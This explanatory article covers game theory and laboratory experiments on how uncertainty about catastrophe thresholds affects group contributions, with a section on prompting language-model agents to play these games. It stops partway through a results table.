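# How uncertainty about catastrophe thresholds shapes cooperation by AI negotiators

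## Catastrophe thresholds and the games used to study them

A catastrophe threshold is a level that collective effort must reach, or that collective damage must stay below, to avoid a large loss for everyone. The usual example is enough warming to melt a polar ice sheet. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) adds space debris dense enough to make an orbit unusable, antibiotic use that leaves a disease drug-resistant, and the minimum population of a fish stock. In each case many parties share the loss, each gives something up by holding back, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. Economists and psychologists study these situations by having people play games for money. Computer scientists have begun to run the same games with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because programs built on these models increasingly act for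 people in situations where the outcome depends on several parties' decisions.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, ten people at linked computers can each buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pot. If the pot ends up with fewer than 150 chips, each person loses €15, so the group can avoid the loss if everyone contributes 15 chips. In another version, the number needed is between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a spinning wheel picks it after everyone has paid. The average requirement is still 150, and the loss and the price of a chip are the same. People usually reach the known target but often miss the unknown one. Whether AI systems bargaining on people's behalf would do any better is an open question.

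### Free riding, dilemmas and coordination

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whoever paid for it. The chips are a public good even without the disaster, because every chip in the pot pays €0.05 to each of the ten players, or €0.50 to the group. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each, so buying one costs the buyer a net €0.05 and gives the other nine players a total of €0.45.

Suppose no disaster is possible. Each player starts with €11. If all ten buy their ten cheap chips, each finishes with €15.00. A player who buys none while the other nine buy theirs finishes with €15.50. This is free riding, which means sharing a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the temptation to three conditions. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others give, contributing probably costs a member more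 than they get back from it, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. If all ten players reason this way, nobody buys anything and each finishes with €11.00.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. A player who alone switched to buying ten chips would end up with €10.50 instead of €11.00. A game is a prisoners' dilemma if each player does best by not contributing, although all would be better off if all contributed. In early 1950, the mathematicians Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a two-player version a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists.

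In a coordination game, contributing is each player's best choice if enough others contribute. *The Stag Hunt*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a two-player example. Two hunters who both go after a stag get 4 points each, and two who both go after hares get 1 each. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter 0. Each hunter does best by hunting what they expect the other to hunt, which earns 4 instead of 2 for the stag and 1 instead of 0 for hares. The two matching outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one with the stag.

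A known catastrophe threshold can turn the dilemma into a game of this second kind. The table shows one player's final balance under the chip rules, first when no disaster is possible and then when each player loses €15 if the pot falls short of 150. "Contributes" means buying ten chips in the upper two rows and 15 in the lower two, where the last five cost €1.00 each.

| Situation | Player contributes | Player contributes nothing |
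|---|---|---|
| No disaster; the other nine give 10 chips each | €15.00 | €15.50 |
| No disaster; the other nine give nothing | €10.50 | €11.00 |
| Disaster below 150; the other nine give 15 chips each | €12.50 | €2.75 |
| Disaster below 150; the other nine give nothing | −€9.25 | −€4.00 |

In the third row, free riding costs the free rider almost €10, because the pot then holds 135 chips and the disaster strikes. David Hume described the same mechanism in the eighteenth century (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the whole project fails if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people cannot, because each will try to leave the work to the others. When the threshold is known exactly, ten players are in the same position as the two neighbours. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing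 climate change* applies the argument to large emitters such as China and the United States, saying that if avoiding a known threshold requires their cuts, and each is confident that enough others will act, cutting emissions is in each one's own interest.

The group can still fail, as the last row shows. If nobody else contributes, a player who does only loses more, so everyone contributing nothing is a Nash equilibrium here too.

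### Four kinds of uncertainty

Threshold uncertainty means not knowing where the threshold lies. When the wheel runs from 100 to 200, a group with *Q* chips in the pot, for *Q* within that range, avoids the disaster with probability (*Q* − 100)/100. The group has a 20% chance of avoiding it with 120 chips and a 50% chance with 150, and is certain to avoid it only with 200.

Impact uncertainty means not knowing how large the loss will be if the group misses the threshold. To create it, Barrett and Dannenberg fixed the threshold at 150 chips and used the wheel to set the loss between €10 and €20. A group that reaches 150 chips avoids the loss wherever the arrow stops.

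Players may also be unsure whether missing the target will cause any loss. In many experiments, a group that misses its target suffers the disaster only with a stated probability, such as 90%, and otherwise avoids the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg count this as a special case of impact uncertainty, with a loss that is either total or zero. The distinction still matters, because players can gamble on the disaster not happening, but they can't gamble on avoiding a loss that is always at least €10. In both cases, players know exactly what they must do to be safe, which they don't know under threshold uncertainty.

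Under ambiguity, players do not know even the probabilities of the possible thresholds. This is hard to create in a laboratory because whoever programs the draw normally knows the odds. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) used 13 possible thresholds, from €0 to €240 in steps of €20, and 52 balls marked with those values. In the treatment with known odds, each value had four balls. In the ambiguous treatment, one participant went to another room before the game and distributed the 52 balls over the values however they liked, without knowing what the balls were for. The other participants knew only that this was the procedure. At the end, a volunteer drew one ball in public to determine the threshold.

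The experimenters deliberately kept the distribution unknown to themselves as well, because people react differently to unknown odds when they think somebody else has better information. Dannenberg and colleagues argue that nobody has better information about natural tipping points. The possible thresholds ranged from one that would be met even if nobody contributed to one that required the players to contribute everything they had.

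### The one-shot game with proposals and pledges

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, each of the ten players has ten cheap chips costing €0.10 each and ten expensive ones costing €1.00 each, and decides once how many to contribute. The cheap chips represent ordinary emission cuts, and the expensive ones represent removing carbon dioxide from the air, which costs much more. The group's 100 cheap chips fall short of a target of 150 and only reach the bottom of the range used when the threshold is uncertain, so no group can make itself safe with cheap chips alone. An expensive chip costs more than the €0.50 it returns to the whole group, so contributing one benefits the group only if it helps prevent the catastrophe.

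Before they contribute, the players can communicate only by proposing a total for the group and pledging an amount of their own. Everyone sees all the proposals and pledges, which are non-binding. The players then choose their actual contributions simultaneously. If the loss or the threshold is uncertain, the wheel determines it afterwards, in full view of the players.

The experiment had four treatments: everything certain, only the loss uncertain, only the threshold uncertain, and both uncertain. The players were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, with ten groups in each treatment. They first played five practice rounds with changing partners. Every player also had a separate €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall. The instructions did not mention climate change.

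### The ten-round collective-risk game

The other standard design, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, spreads the decision over several rounds. Six players receive 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. After each round, everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, all players keep what they have left. If it does not, they lose all of it with probability *p*. The fair share, which is the target divided equally among the players, is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

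Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, trace the idea of splitting the payment into small instalments to the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that two parties afraid of being cheated over a large sum can test each other's good faith at little risk with a series of small ones. The rounds also let players wait for others to go first.

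Whether the game is a coordination game depends on *p*. If a group is heading for exactly 120 units, a player who gives *x* units in total keeps 40 − *x* for certain. A player who gives nothing instead makes the group miss the target and keeps 40 units with probability 1 − *p*, which is worth 40(1 − *p*) on average. A player who cares only about average earnings therefore does at least as well by contributing as long as *x* is no more than 40*p*. Six such contributions can add up to 120 only if *p* is at least one half. At a risk of 90%, a player who gives the fair share keeps 20 units, compared with an average of 4 from giving nothing. At a risk of 10%, giving nothing earns an average of 36, and no equilibrium reaches the target.

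When the risk is above one half, there are many equilibria. Some are unfair, as Hilbe and colleagues note. For example, at a risk of 90%, four players can give 30 units each while two give nothing. None of the four gains by stopping, because each keeps 10 units for certain by contributing and would average only 4 by giving nothing. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium at any risk short of certainty. The players therefore share an interest in reaching 120 units but have conflicting interests over who pays.

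In the collective-risk game, contributions bring no benefit if the group misses the target, whereas each chip contributed in the one-shot game returns something to everyone even if the group falls short. The loss in the one-shot game is also a separate sum that is the same for all players, while in the collective-risk game it is whatever money the player still has, so people who have already given a lot have less left to protect.

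Later experimenters have combined the two designs. Dannenberg and colleagues kept the six players and ten rounds, added non-binding group proposals before rounds 1 and 6, and replaced the lottery with a certain loss of 90% of remaining money. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) used groups of five, whose members made both proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6. Some groups faced a fixed threshold of 100 or 150 tokens, and others faced a random one, for instance between 50 and 150.

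### How a language model takes part

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions or messages. An AI negotiator is a language-model agent that bargains or commits resources on behalf of a person, company or state, called its principal. Because the model only takes in and produces text, the experimenter has to describe the game in writing and extract a decision from the reply.

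*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes the full procedure for the ten-round game. In every round, a program sends a separate prompt for each of the six positions. Each prompt contains the rules, the round number, the player's remaining money and a list of what every player gave in every earlier round. In the paper's printed example, from round 3, the player in position 3 has 36 units left, and the six players gave 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 2 in the first round and 2, 0, 2, 2, 4 and 2 in the second. The model has no memory of earlier calls, so this list is its only record of earlier rounds. The prompt does not include the pool's running total (26 at this point), so the model can only get it by adding up the contributions. All six calls show the same history, which makes the choices simultaneous.

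The prompt ends with an instruction to finish the reply with a line containing the word "CONTRIBUTION" and one of the numbers 0, 2 or 4. The program reads that line and enters the move. If a reply doesn't include a permitted amount, the program prompts the model again, up to three times. Only two of 187,000 decisions lacked the required line. To make the threshold uncertain, an experimenter only has to replace the number 120 with a range and draw the value after the last round.

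A model in this position is not yet a full AI negotiator, because it cannot send messages to the other players and has no principal. The wording of the prompt can also steer it. Barrett and Dannenberg kept their instructions neutral, but Huynh and colleagues, in their basic prompt, call the pool a "climate account", use the word "must" for the target and mention the equal split twice.

Tests of this sort can answer three different questions. The first is whether models behave as people do, which requires comparing them with people playing under the same rules. The second is whether a model plays well for its principal, which requires comparing its earnings with the most it could have earned against the same partners. The third is whether the group avoids the disaster. A model that reproduced human failures exactly would be valuable for predicting the outcome of negotiations between people,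 but it would be a poor choice to represent anyone in them.

An agent can also do the best it can for its principal whether or not its group succeeds. Suppose five partners give 4 units in every round of the collective-risk game. They reach the target without the agent's help, so it serves its principal best by giving nothing. If the five partners never give anything, the agent can't reach the target alone, and giving nothing is again best. Reaching the target can also leave everyone worse off on average. At a risk of 10%, six players who reach it keep 20 units each, but they would have kept an average of 36 if none of them had contributed.

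Ranking agents by who earns most within a group is misleading too. Huynh and colleagues prove that, unless disaster is certain, whoever gives less has higher expected earnings than those in the same group who give more, whether or not the group succeeds. Suppose the risk of disaster is 90%, five partners give 20 units each over the game and the agent gives 18. The pool reaches 118, two units short of the threshold. The agent can expect 2.2 units and each partner 2.0, so the agent ranks first, even though everyone would have kept 20 if it had given two more units.

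The goal stated in the prompt matters for the same reason. Huynh and colleagues stated no goal in their basic version, and in another version they told the model that only its own final cash payoff counted. Without such an instruction, a model that gives away more than it needs to has not failed a principal, because nobody asked it to make money.

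## Theory: why an unknown threshold changes the incentives

Self-interest can lead a group to avoid a catastrophe only if each player gains by contributing their last unit. When the threshold is known, that gain is large, because without the unit the group falls short and everyone suffers the loss. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, one more unit makes the catastrophe only slightly less likely, and the giver may lose more by contributing it than they gain from the lower risk. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how wide the range can be before this happens.

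### The Barrett and Dannenberg model

The model has *N* identical players, who stand for countries. Each can contribute a limited number of units by a cheap method, at a cost of *cA* per unit, and a limited number by an expensive method, at *cB* per unit. Every unit gives every player a benefit *b*, whoever paid for it. If the total, *Q*, falls short of the threshold, each player also suffers a loss *X*. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between *Qmin* and *Qmax*. For a total within that range, a player who contributes *a* cheap units and *e* expensive ones has an average payoff of

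*b* × *Q* − *cA* × *a* − *cB* × *e* − *X* × [1 − (*Q* − *Qmin*) / (*Qmax* − *Qmin*)]

where the square brackets contain the probability of disaster. Below the range the disaster is certain, and above it the players are safe.

A cheap unit costs more than *b* but less than *bN*, its benefit to the whole group. An expensive unit costs more than *bN*, and the cheap units alone cannot take the group past *Qmin*. In the one-shot game with poker chips, *N* is 10, *cA* is €0.10, *cB* is €1.00, *b* is €0.05 and *X* is €15.

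### Two equilibria when the threshold is known

When players know the threshold is 150 chips, everyone giving 15 and everyone giving nothing are both equilibria. If nine players give 15 each, the tenth saves €6.00 by giving nothing but forgoes the €0.75 that 15 more chips would have returned. The net saving of €5.25 is less than the €15 that player loses because the group misses the threshold.

There is no safe equilibrium if the loss is small. The last five chips cost each player €5.00 and, when all ten players buy them, return €2.50 to each in ordinary benefits. The group is therefore better off reaching 150 whenever the loss is above €2.50. With a loss between €2.50 and €5.25, everyone would like the group to reach 150, but each player does better by free riding. Barrett and Dannenberg chose numbers for their experiment that avoid this range.

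### The dividing line

When the threshold is uncertain and the total lies within the range, one more chip reduces the probability of disaster by 1/(*Qmax* − *Qmin*). To the giver this is worth *X*/(*Qmax* − *Qmin*) on average, in addition to the ordinary benefit *b*. An expensive chip pays for itself only if

*b* + *X* / (*Qmax* − *Qmin*) ≥ *cB*

or, after rearranging,

*Qmax* − *Qmin* ≤ *X* / (*cB* − *b*).

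The right-hand side is the dividing line, which in the experiment is 15 divided by 0.95, or 15.8 chips. For each of the four ranges that Barrett and Dannenberg tested, the table gives the formula's average return on one expensive chip, which costs €1.00, when the total is within the range.

| Possible thresholds | Width | Return to the giver | Return to the group | Total contributed in equilibrium |
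|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 155 or 0 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 0 |

In the top row, each expensive chip earns the player who gives it a profit until the pot reaches 155. When the players contribute enough to make the group safe, some giving 15 chips and others 16, no player gains by withholding a few. Withholding all of them doesn't help either, because it saves at most €6.20 and takes the pot below 145, where the €15 loss is certain. It is still an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, so this remains a coordination game.

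In the other three rows no player buys an expensive chip, whatever the others do. The pot then holds at most 100 cheap chips, which is too few to reduce the risk. A cheap chip therefore returns only €0.05 of the €0.10 it costs, so nobody buys those either, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

Under the widest range of possible thresholds, if all ten players give all 20 of their chips, they are safe and finish with €10.00 each. A single player who holds back the ten expensive chips saves €10.00 and loses only €2.00 on average, finishing with an average of €18.00. If everyone gives nothing, each player finishes €4.00 in debt, which is €14.00 less than if everyone had given all their chips.

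The number of players doesn't appear in the formula for the dividing line because a self-interested player counts only their own loss. A group deciding together would count all ten losses and find an expensive chip worthwhile for any range up to 300 chips wide. For ranges between 15.8 and 300 chips, the players face a prisoners' dilemma. With a range of 100, the loss would have to be €95 per player instead of €15 to make the game a coordination game again.

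The theory predicts an abrupt change. Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 leaves the average at 150 and raises the amount needed for complete safety only from 155 to 160, yet the safe equilibrium disappears. Students in the laboratory also behaved very differently depending on whether the safe equilibrium existed, though most still contributed something when it did not.

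### Uncertainty about the size of the loss

Impact uncertainty has no such effect. In the payoff formula, the loss *X* is only ever multiplied by the probability of disaster, so a risk-neutral player, who cares only about average payoffs, can replace an uncertain loss with its average. When the wheel sets the loss between €10 and €20, the player's best choice is the same as if the loss were fixed at the average of €15.

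With these numbers, the conclusion doesn't depend on players being risk neutral. A free rider in a group heading for 150 chips saves €5.25, but the smallest possible loss is €10, so free riding is a mistake whatever the loss turns out to be. A range from €0 to €30 would have the same average, but a player who likes to gamble could free ride in the hope of losing less than €5.25. If both the loss and the threshold are uncertain, the average loss goes into the formula for the dividing line, which stays at 15.8.

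### Treaties and the shape of the uncertainty

The argument carries over to countries that can sign treaties. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) models a country's cost of cutting emissions by *q* units as *cq*²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and the remaining countries each choose their own. A treaty is self-enforcing if no country wants to join or leave and the members don't want to change its terms.

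Barrett's example has 20 countries, a threshold of 600 units, and *b* and *c* both equal to 1. Each country's share is 30 units, whereas a country with no catastrophe to fear would cut 1. A country that cut 1 unit instead of 30 would save 449.5 in costs and forgo 29 in ordinary benefits, a net gain of 420.5. If the loss from catastrophe is at least that large, a treaty with all 20 members can avoid catastrophe without penalties. With a loss of 800, a country that left the treaty would end up cutting 41 units instead of 30, because the remaining members would cut as little as they could while still making it worthwhile for the outsider to close the gap.

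If the threshold is instead uncertain, lying between 590 and 610, the loss that justifies complete safety rises only from 50 to 55 for the countries jointly. For a country acting alone, it rises from 420.5 to 590 under Barrett's formula for the best response. With a range from 550 to 650, the losses are 78 and 3,150 respectively. (Barrett's own table lists even larger losses for countries acting alone, but they don't follow from this formula.) Uncertainty can therefore lead countries to want larger cuts as a group but make smaller ones in practice.

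Barrett's explanation is that a country that slightly reduces its effort causes the whole catastrophe when the threshold is known, but only slightly raises the expected damage when it is unknown. Barrett jokes that a machine programmed to set off a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the problem.

A uniform distribution is a more favourable assumption for cooperation than a bell curve, because the benefit of further units still stops abruptly at *Qmax*. Each unit within the range reduces the risk by the same amount, and units above it do nothing. In the game with poker chips, every expensive chip costs the same, so players who find the first chip within the range worth buying also find the last one worth buying. In Barrett's treaty model, each further unit costs more, so countries may stop partway, but if the loss is large enough they go all the way to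 *Qmax*. Under a bell-shaped distribution, the reduction in risk from each further unit shrinks towards zero near the top, and countries stop before they are completely safe. They may still be able to coordinate on a partial reduction in risk, but only if the loss is very large, the curve very narrow and the number of countries small. Whether extreme thresholds are very unlikely or only fairly unlikely makes little difference in Barrett's model.

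### Models in which uncertainty raises contributions

Other economists' results seem to point the opposite way, because they show that uncertainty can raise contributions. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, studied a good that a group receives only if contributions cover its cost, which the players don't know when they contribute. The best equilibria provide the good efficiently when the cost is known, but players often provide too little in every equilibrium when it is unknown. For some cost distributions this happens with arbitrarily little uncertainty, and it always happens with enough uncertainty. They also found, however, that contributions often rise when uncertainty first increases. McBride (2006), in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*, proved for a large class of threshold distributions that more uncertainty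 raises contributions if the good is valuable enough.

In the model in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010), each player either contributes one unit, at cost *c*, or doesn't. If enough players contribute, everyone receives a good worth *v*. A contribution is pivotal if the group would reach the threshold with it but not without it. Players who care only about average payoffs contribute if their probability of being pivotal is at least *c*/*v*. McBride illustrates this result with five players and an average threshold of three contributors. The table shows how many players contribute in the equilibrium with the most contributors.

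| Cost as a share of the good's value | Threshold known to be 3 | Equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4 | Equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 30% | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 45% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With three possible thresholds, each of four contributors has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal. That chance is high enough to justify contributing at a cost of 30%, but not at 45%. With five possible thresholds, the chance falls to one in five.

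This is the dividing line in another form. With *k* equally likely thresholds, players contribute if *k* is no more than *v*/*c*, the value at stake divided by the cost of a unit. Barrett and Dannenberg's line reduces to the same ratio, *X*/*cB*, if contributions bring no ordinary benefit. In their model, contributions also rise with uncertainty as long as the range stays inside the line, from 150 chips with a known threshold to 155 with a range of 145 to 155. The two theories differ mainly in which side of the line they emphasize. McBride's condition that the good be "valuable enough" becomes harder to meet as a uniform range widens, and for any fixed value, a wide enough range ends contributions.

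McBride's players gain something when they succeed, while Barrett and Dannenberg's avoid a loss, but this difference doesn't matter to anyone who cares only about average payoffs. Higher contributions are not good in themselves. In the 30% row, four people contribute instead of three when they don't know the threshold, but they get the same good.

The shape of the distribution can matter more than its width. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* gives an example with five players in its working-paper version (McBride, 2004). The threshold is one contributor with a probability of 54%, and two, three, four or five with probabilities of 13%, 12%, 11% and 10%. Contributing costs a player 14% of the good's value. One player contributes, which gives the group a 54% chance of success. A second contribution would add only 13 percentage points, less than the 14 needed to justify its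 cost to the player, so the group stops there. If all five contributed, success would be certain and the group's total net benefit would be about two thirds higher. If the five thresholds were equally likely, each player would have a 20% chance of being pivotal and all five would contribute. The group does worse with the uneven distribution even though the average threshold is lower, at 2.1 contributors instead of 3.

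For a risk-neutral player, an unknown threshold is equivalent to a known curve along which the risk of disaster falls as contributions rise. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (*Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, 2016) developed a way to analyse any such curve. They too found that its shape strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

### Cautious, unequal and repeated players

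Few people are exactly risk-neutral, and risk aversion could keep a group cooperating slightly beyond the dividing line. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a range of 140 to 160, each player finishes with €12.00 if everyone gives 16 chips. A player who holds back six expensive chips has a 70% chance of €17.70 and a 30% chance of €2.70, an average of €13.20. Someone cautious might well prefer the certain €12.00. With a range of 100 to 200, risk aversion would have to be extreme to sustain cooperation, because the choice is between a certain €10.00 and a gamble with a 90% chance of €19.50 and a 10% chance of €4.50.

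Risk aversion can also discourage contributing. McBride points out that risk-averse players worry less about giving more than the group needs and more about contributing when the group misses the threshold anyway. Whether they contribute therefore depends on how much they trust the others to do so.

The economist Martin Weitzman considered a far more extreme case, in which the harm from ever larger catastrophes grows at least as fast as their probability shrinks. This makes the expected gain from cutting emissions infinite. Barrett observes that every country should then cut its emissions whatever the others do, so free riding would no longer be a problem. The result holds only if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, and Barrett's model does not assume this.

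Differences in how much players stand to lose can help the group avoid the disaster. Suppose the range is again 140 to 160, but five players stand to lose €25 and five stand to lose €5, so the average loss is still €15. An expensive chip now returns €1.30 to each player with a large loss, and those five buy all 20 of their chips. For the other five, only the cheap chips are worth buying, so they buy ten each. The pot holds 150 chips, the group has a 50% chance of avoiding the disaster, and no player gains by changing their own choice. Ten players who each stood to lose €15 would give nothing. *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2010) analyses a related game in which players value the good differently, may contribute any amount, and get their money back if the total falls short. It identifies conditions under which there is exactly one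 equilibrium, and shows that the players' strategies become very simple when the threshold is uniformly distributed.

Repeated decisions could matter more, because players can respond to one another. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, analysed the ten-round game with 13 equally likely thresholds, spaced €20 apart from €0 to €240. The group's average earnings are highest when it contributes €100 in total, which gives it a 46% chance of success. Contributing €120, or €2 per player per round, is almost as good. They argue that both totals are equilibria, so the players face a coordination problem despite the very wide range. They attribute this to the gaps between the possible thresholds, which make the chance of success rise in small steps rather than smoothly.

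The argument is clearest in the last round. Suppose all six players have given €2 in each of the first nine rounds, so the pot holds €108. If the other five give €2 again, a player who does the same can expect €11.69 on average. A player who gives nothing can expect only €11.34, because the pot reaches only €118, below one of the possible thresholds. But a player who gave nothing from the start would average €20.62 if the other five still gave €20 each. High contributions can therefore last through the early rounds only if players respond to a free rider by giving less themselves.

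Barrett doubts that repeated interaction helps countries cooperate much. Countries that punish a free rider by cutting their own contributions also hurt themselves, so they have reason to renegotiate the treaty instead of carrying out the threat.

### Simulated evolution

The models so far assume that players can work out their best choice. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated a population of players who don't. Randomly drawn groups of six repeatedly played the ten-round collective-risk game, in which the target is half of the group's total money. A strategy consisted of a cut-off for each round and two contributions, one for when the pool was above the cut-off and one for when it was below. Strategies that earned more on average left more copies in the next generation, with occasional random changes.

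When the target was exact and the risk high, the strategy that came to dominate was to give nothing in the first half of the game and the full fair share in the second. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen added bell-shaped random noise to the target, players began to contribute only at higher levels of risk. In one comparison, groups reached an exact target in 95% of games, a noisy target in 80% and a still noisier one in 50%. More players gave nothing, more gave above their fair share, and fewer gave exactly the fair share.

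The simulations support the prediction that an uncertain target lowers success, though success fell gradually and did not collapse at a dividing line. They are weaker evidence that uncertainty makes players less willing to contribute. If the target is equally likely to be above or below half of the group's money, a group that always gives exactly half will miss it in half of all games. Average contributions in the noisy simulations still reached half of the players' money when the risk was high enough, so much of the fall in the success rate to 50% could have occurred without more free riding.

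## Experiments in which people decide once

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the theory twice with students in Magdeburg, who played the one-shot game with poker chips. In 2012 they compared a known threshold with a wide range of possible thresholds, and in 2014 they looked for the abrupt change the theory predicts at the dividing line.

Much of the students' pay depended on the result. If everyone in a group gave 15 chips and the threshold was 150, each member took home €32.50. If nobody gave anything, each took home €16.00. Both amounts include the separate €20 that they couldn't spend on chips. Before reading the rules, the students had 15 minutes to try out the spinning wheel. They then answered control questions, which the experimenters checked. In one, they worked out the earnings of a player who buys only the ten cheap chips in a group that still reaches 150. Without the €20, that player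 earns €17.50, compared with €12.50 for a player who gives 15, so the students knew about the temptation to free ride before the game began.

### Known and unknown thresholds

The table shows the results of the 2012 experiment, with ten groups of ten players in each column. The uncertain loss was between €10 and €20, and the uncertain threshold between 100 and 200 chips.

| | Everything known | Loss uncertain | Threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
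|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proposal for the group | 151.9 | 149.1 | 166.3 | 167.0 |
| Average pledge per player | 14.7 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Average group contribution | 150.9 | 155.5 | 77.2 | 79.9 |
| Lowest and highest group contribution | 136–159 | 152–161 | 55–107 | 44–120 |
| Groups certain to avoid the catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Players who gave at least what they pledged | 98% | 98% | 18% | 25% |

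Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the catastrophe. Each of the other two failed because one player gave far less than they had pledged. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The other four had chances of 7%, 9%, 14% and 20%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

The least generous group with a known threshold gave more than the most generous group with an unknown one. If knowing the threshold made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first and third columns would arise by chance in about 2 of every 10,000 experiments.

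Groups that were uncertain about the size of the loss gave slightly more than groups that knew everything, though the difference could be due to chance. Making the loss uncertain also made no significant difference when the threshold was already uncertain. But even the smallest possible loss was large enough to make free riding a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when the loss might turn out to be trivial.

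When players knew the threshold, about half gave exactly 15 chips, the fair share. When only the threshold was uncertain, 30% gave nothing and 36% gave exactly 10 chips. The figures were similar when the loss was uncertain too.

### How players used proposals and pledges

Groups could communicate in the same way in every treatment, but what players said reliably predicted what they contributed only when they knew the threshold. In the treatment with no uncertainty, 83% of players proposed a group total of exactly 150, and the average pledge was within half a chip of the average contribution. Players who departed from their pledges usually gave more. A third of players said they chose their contribution mainly to make up for possible shortfalls in others' contributions or to be on the safe side.

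When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the best total for the group was 200, but only 29% of players proposed it. Many said afterwards that a lower target was more realistic or more likely to persuade others to contribute. On average, players proposed a group total of 166 chips, and groups pledged 158 and contributed 77. Proposals were higher than under a known threshold, but contributions were only about half as large. The most common pledge was the maximum of 20 chips, which 32 of the 100 players made, but only two players contributed that many.

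The players' explanations fit these numbers. When everything was known, 71% said they made their pledge mainly to signal what they would give or to build trust. When the threshold was uncertain, only 24% said so, and 66% said they wanted to get others to contribute.

Economists call a promise self-committing if the person who makes it has a reason to keep it once others believe it. A pledge of 15 chips is self-committing when the threshold is 150, but a pledge to buy expensive chips is not when the range of possible thresholds is 100 chips wide. Pledging a large amount costs nothing and might persuade others to give, so a high pledge is weak evidence of what the player will do.

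Players seem to have understood this. When everything was known, 47% said they had trusted the others "very much" to give what they pledged, and 2% said "not at all". When the threshold was uncertain, 10% said "very much" and 41% said "not at all". Answers to a general question about trusting other people were much the same in every treatment, so the students in the uncertain groups trusted less because the game gave them less reason to, not because they were more suspicious by nature.

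To test whether players had misunderstood the odds, which might also have explained the collapse, Barrett and Dannenberg asked them to guess the threshold before the wheel was spun. In some earlier experiments, people sharing a resource of unknown size had overestimated it when the range was wide, and took too much. Here the average guess was 151 chips when only the threshold was uncertain and 153 when the loss was uncertain too, both close to the true average of 150. After the game, about half the players in every treatment said they did not wish at all that they had contributed a different amount. Barrett and Dannenberg take this as a sign that the behaviour would be stable if people played again.

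### Why people still contributed something

Groups facing a wide range of possible thresholds gave 77 chips on average, and no group gave fewer than 44, although the theory predicts that such groups will contribute nothing.

Most of this generosity had little to do with the catastrophe, because contributing cheap chips benefits the group even if the catastrophe happens. A third of the players in the treatment where only the threshold was uncertain said they gave what they did because the chips were cheap, or as a compromise between the group's interest and their own. In experiments on ordinary public goods, which have no threshold, people also often give more than self-interest would suggest but less than would be best for the group.

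The 77 chips gave almost no protection, though they may look like half of what a group needed. The risk starts to fall only past 100 chips, which a group could not reach without expensive chips, and most players bought none of those. The prediction that players would contribute nothing was wrong, but groups did fail to avoid the catastrophe, as predicted.

About 60% of the students chose €20 for certain over a 50% chance of keeping €40. These risk-averse students contributed about as much as the others, and groups with more of them did no better. This is consistent with the calculation that only extreme risk aversion could sustain full contributions when the range is 100 chips wide.

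### The test of the dividing line

Many theories could explain why people behave differently when the threshold is known than when it lies in a range as wide as 100 chips. In 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg tested a more specific prediction. Given the prices and losses in their game, groups should succeed if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips and fail if it is wider. They tested ranges of 145 to 155, 140 to 160 and 135 to 165, with 100 new students for each. The paper reports on 500 students in all, but the other 200, who played with either a known threshold or a range of 100 to 200, come from the 2012 experiment.

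| Possible thresholds | Average group contribution | Lowest and highest | Groups certain to be safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Players who trusted others' pledges "very much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 136–159 | 8 of 10 | 98% | 47% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 148–160 | 4 of 10 | 80% | 47% |
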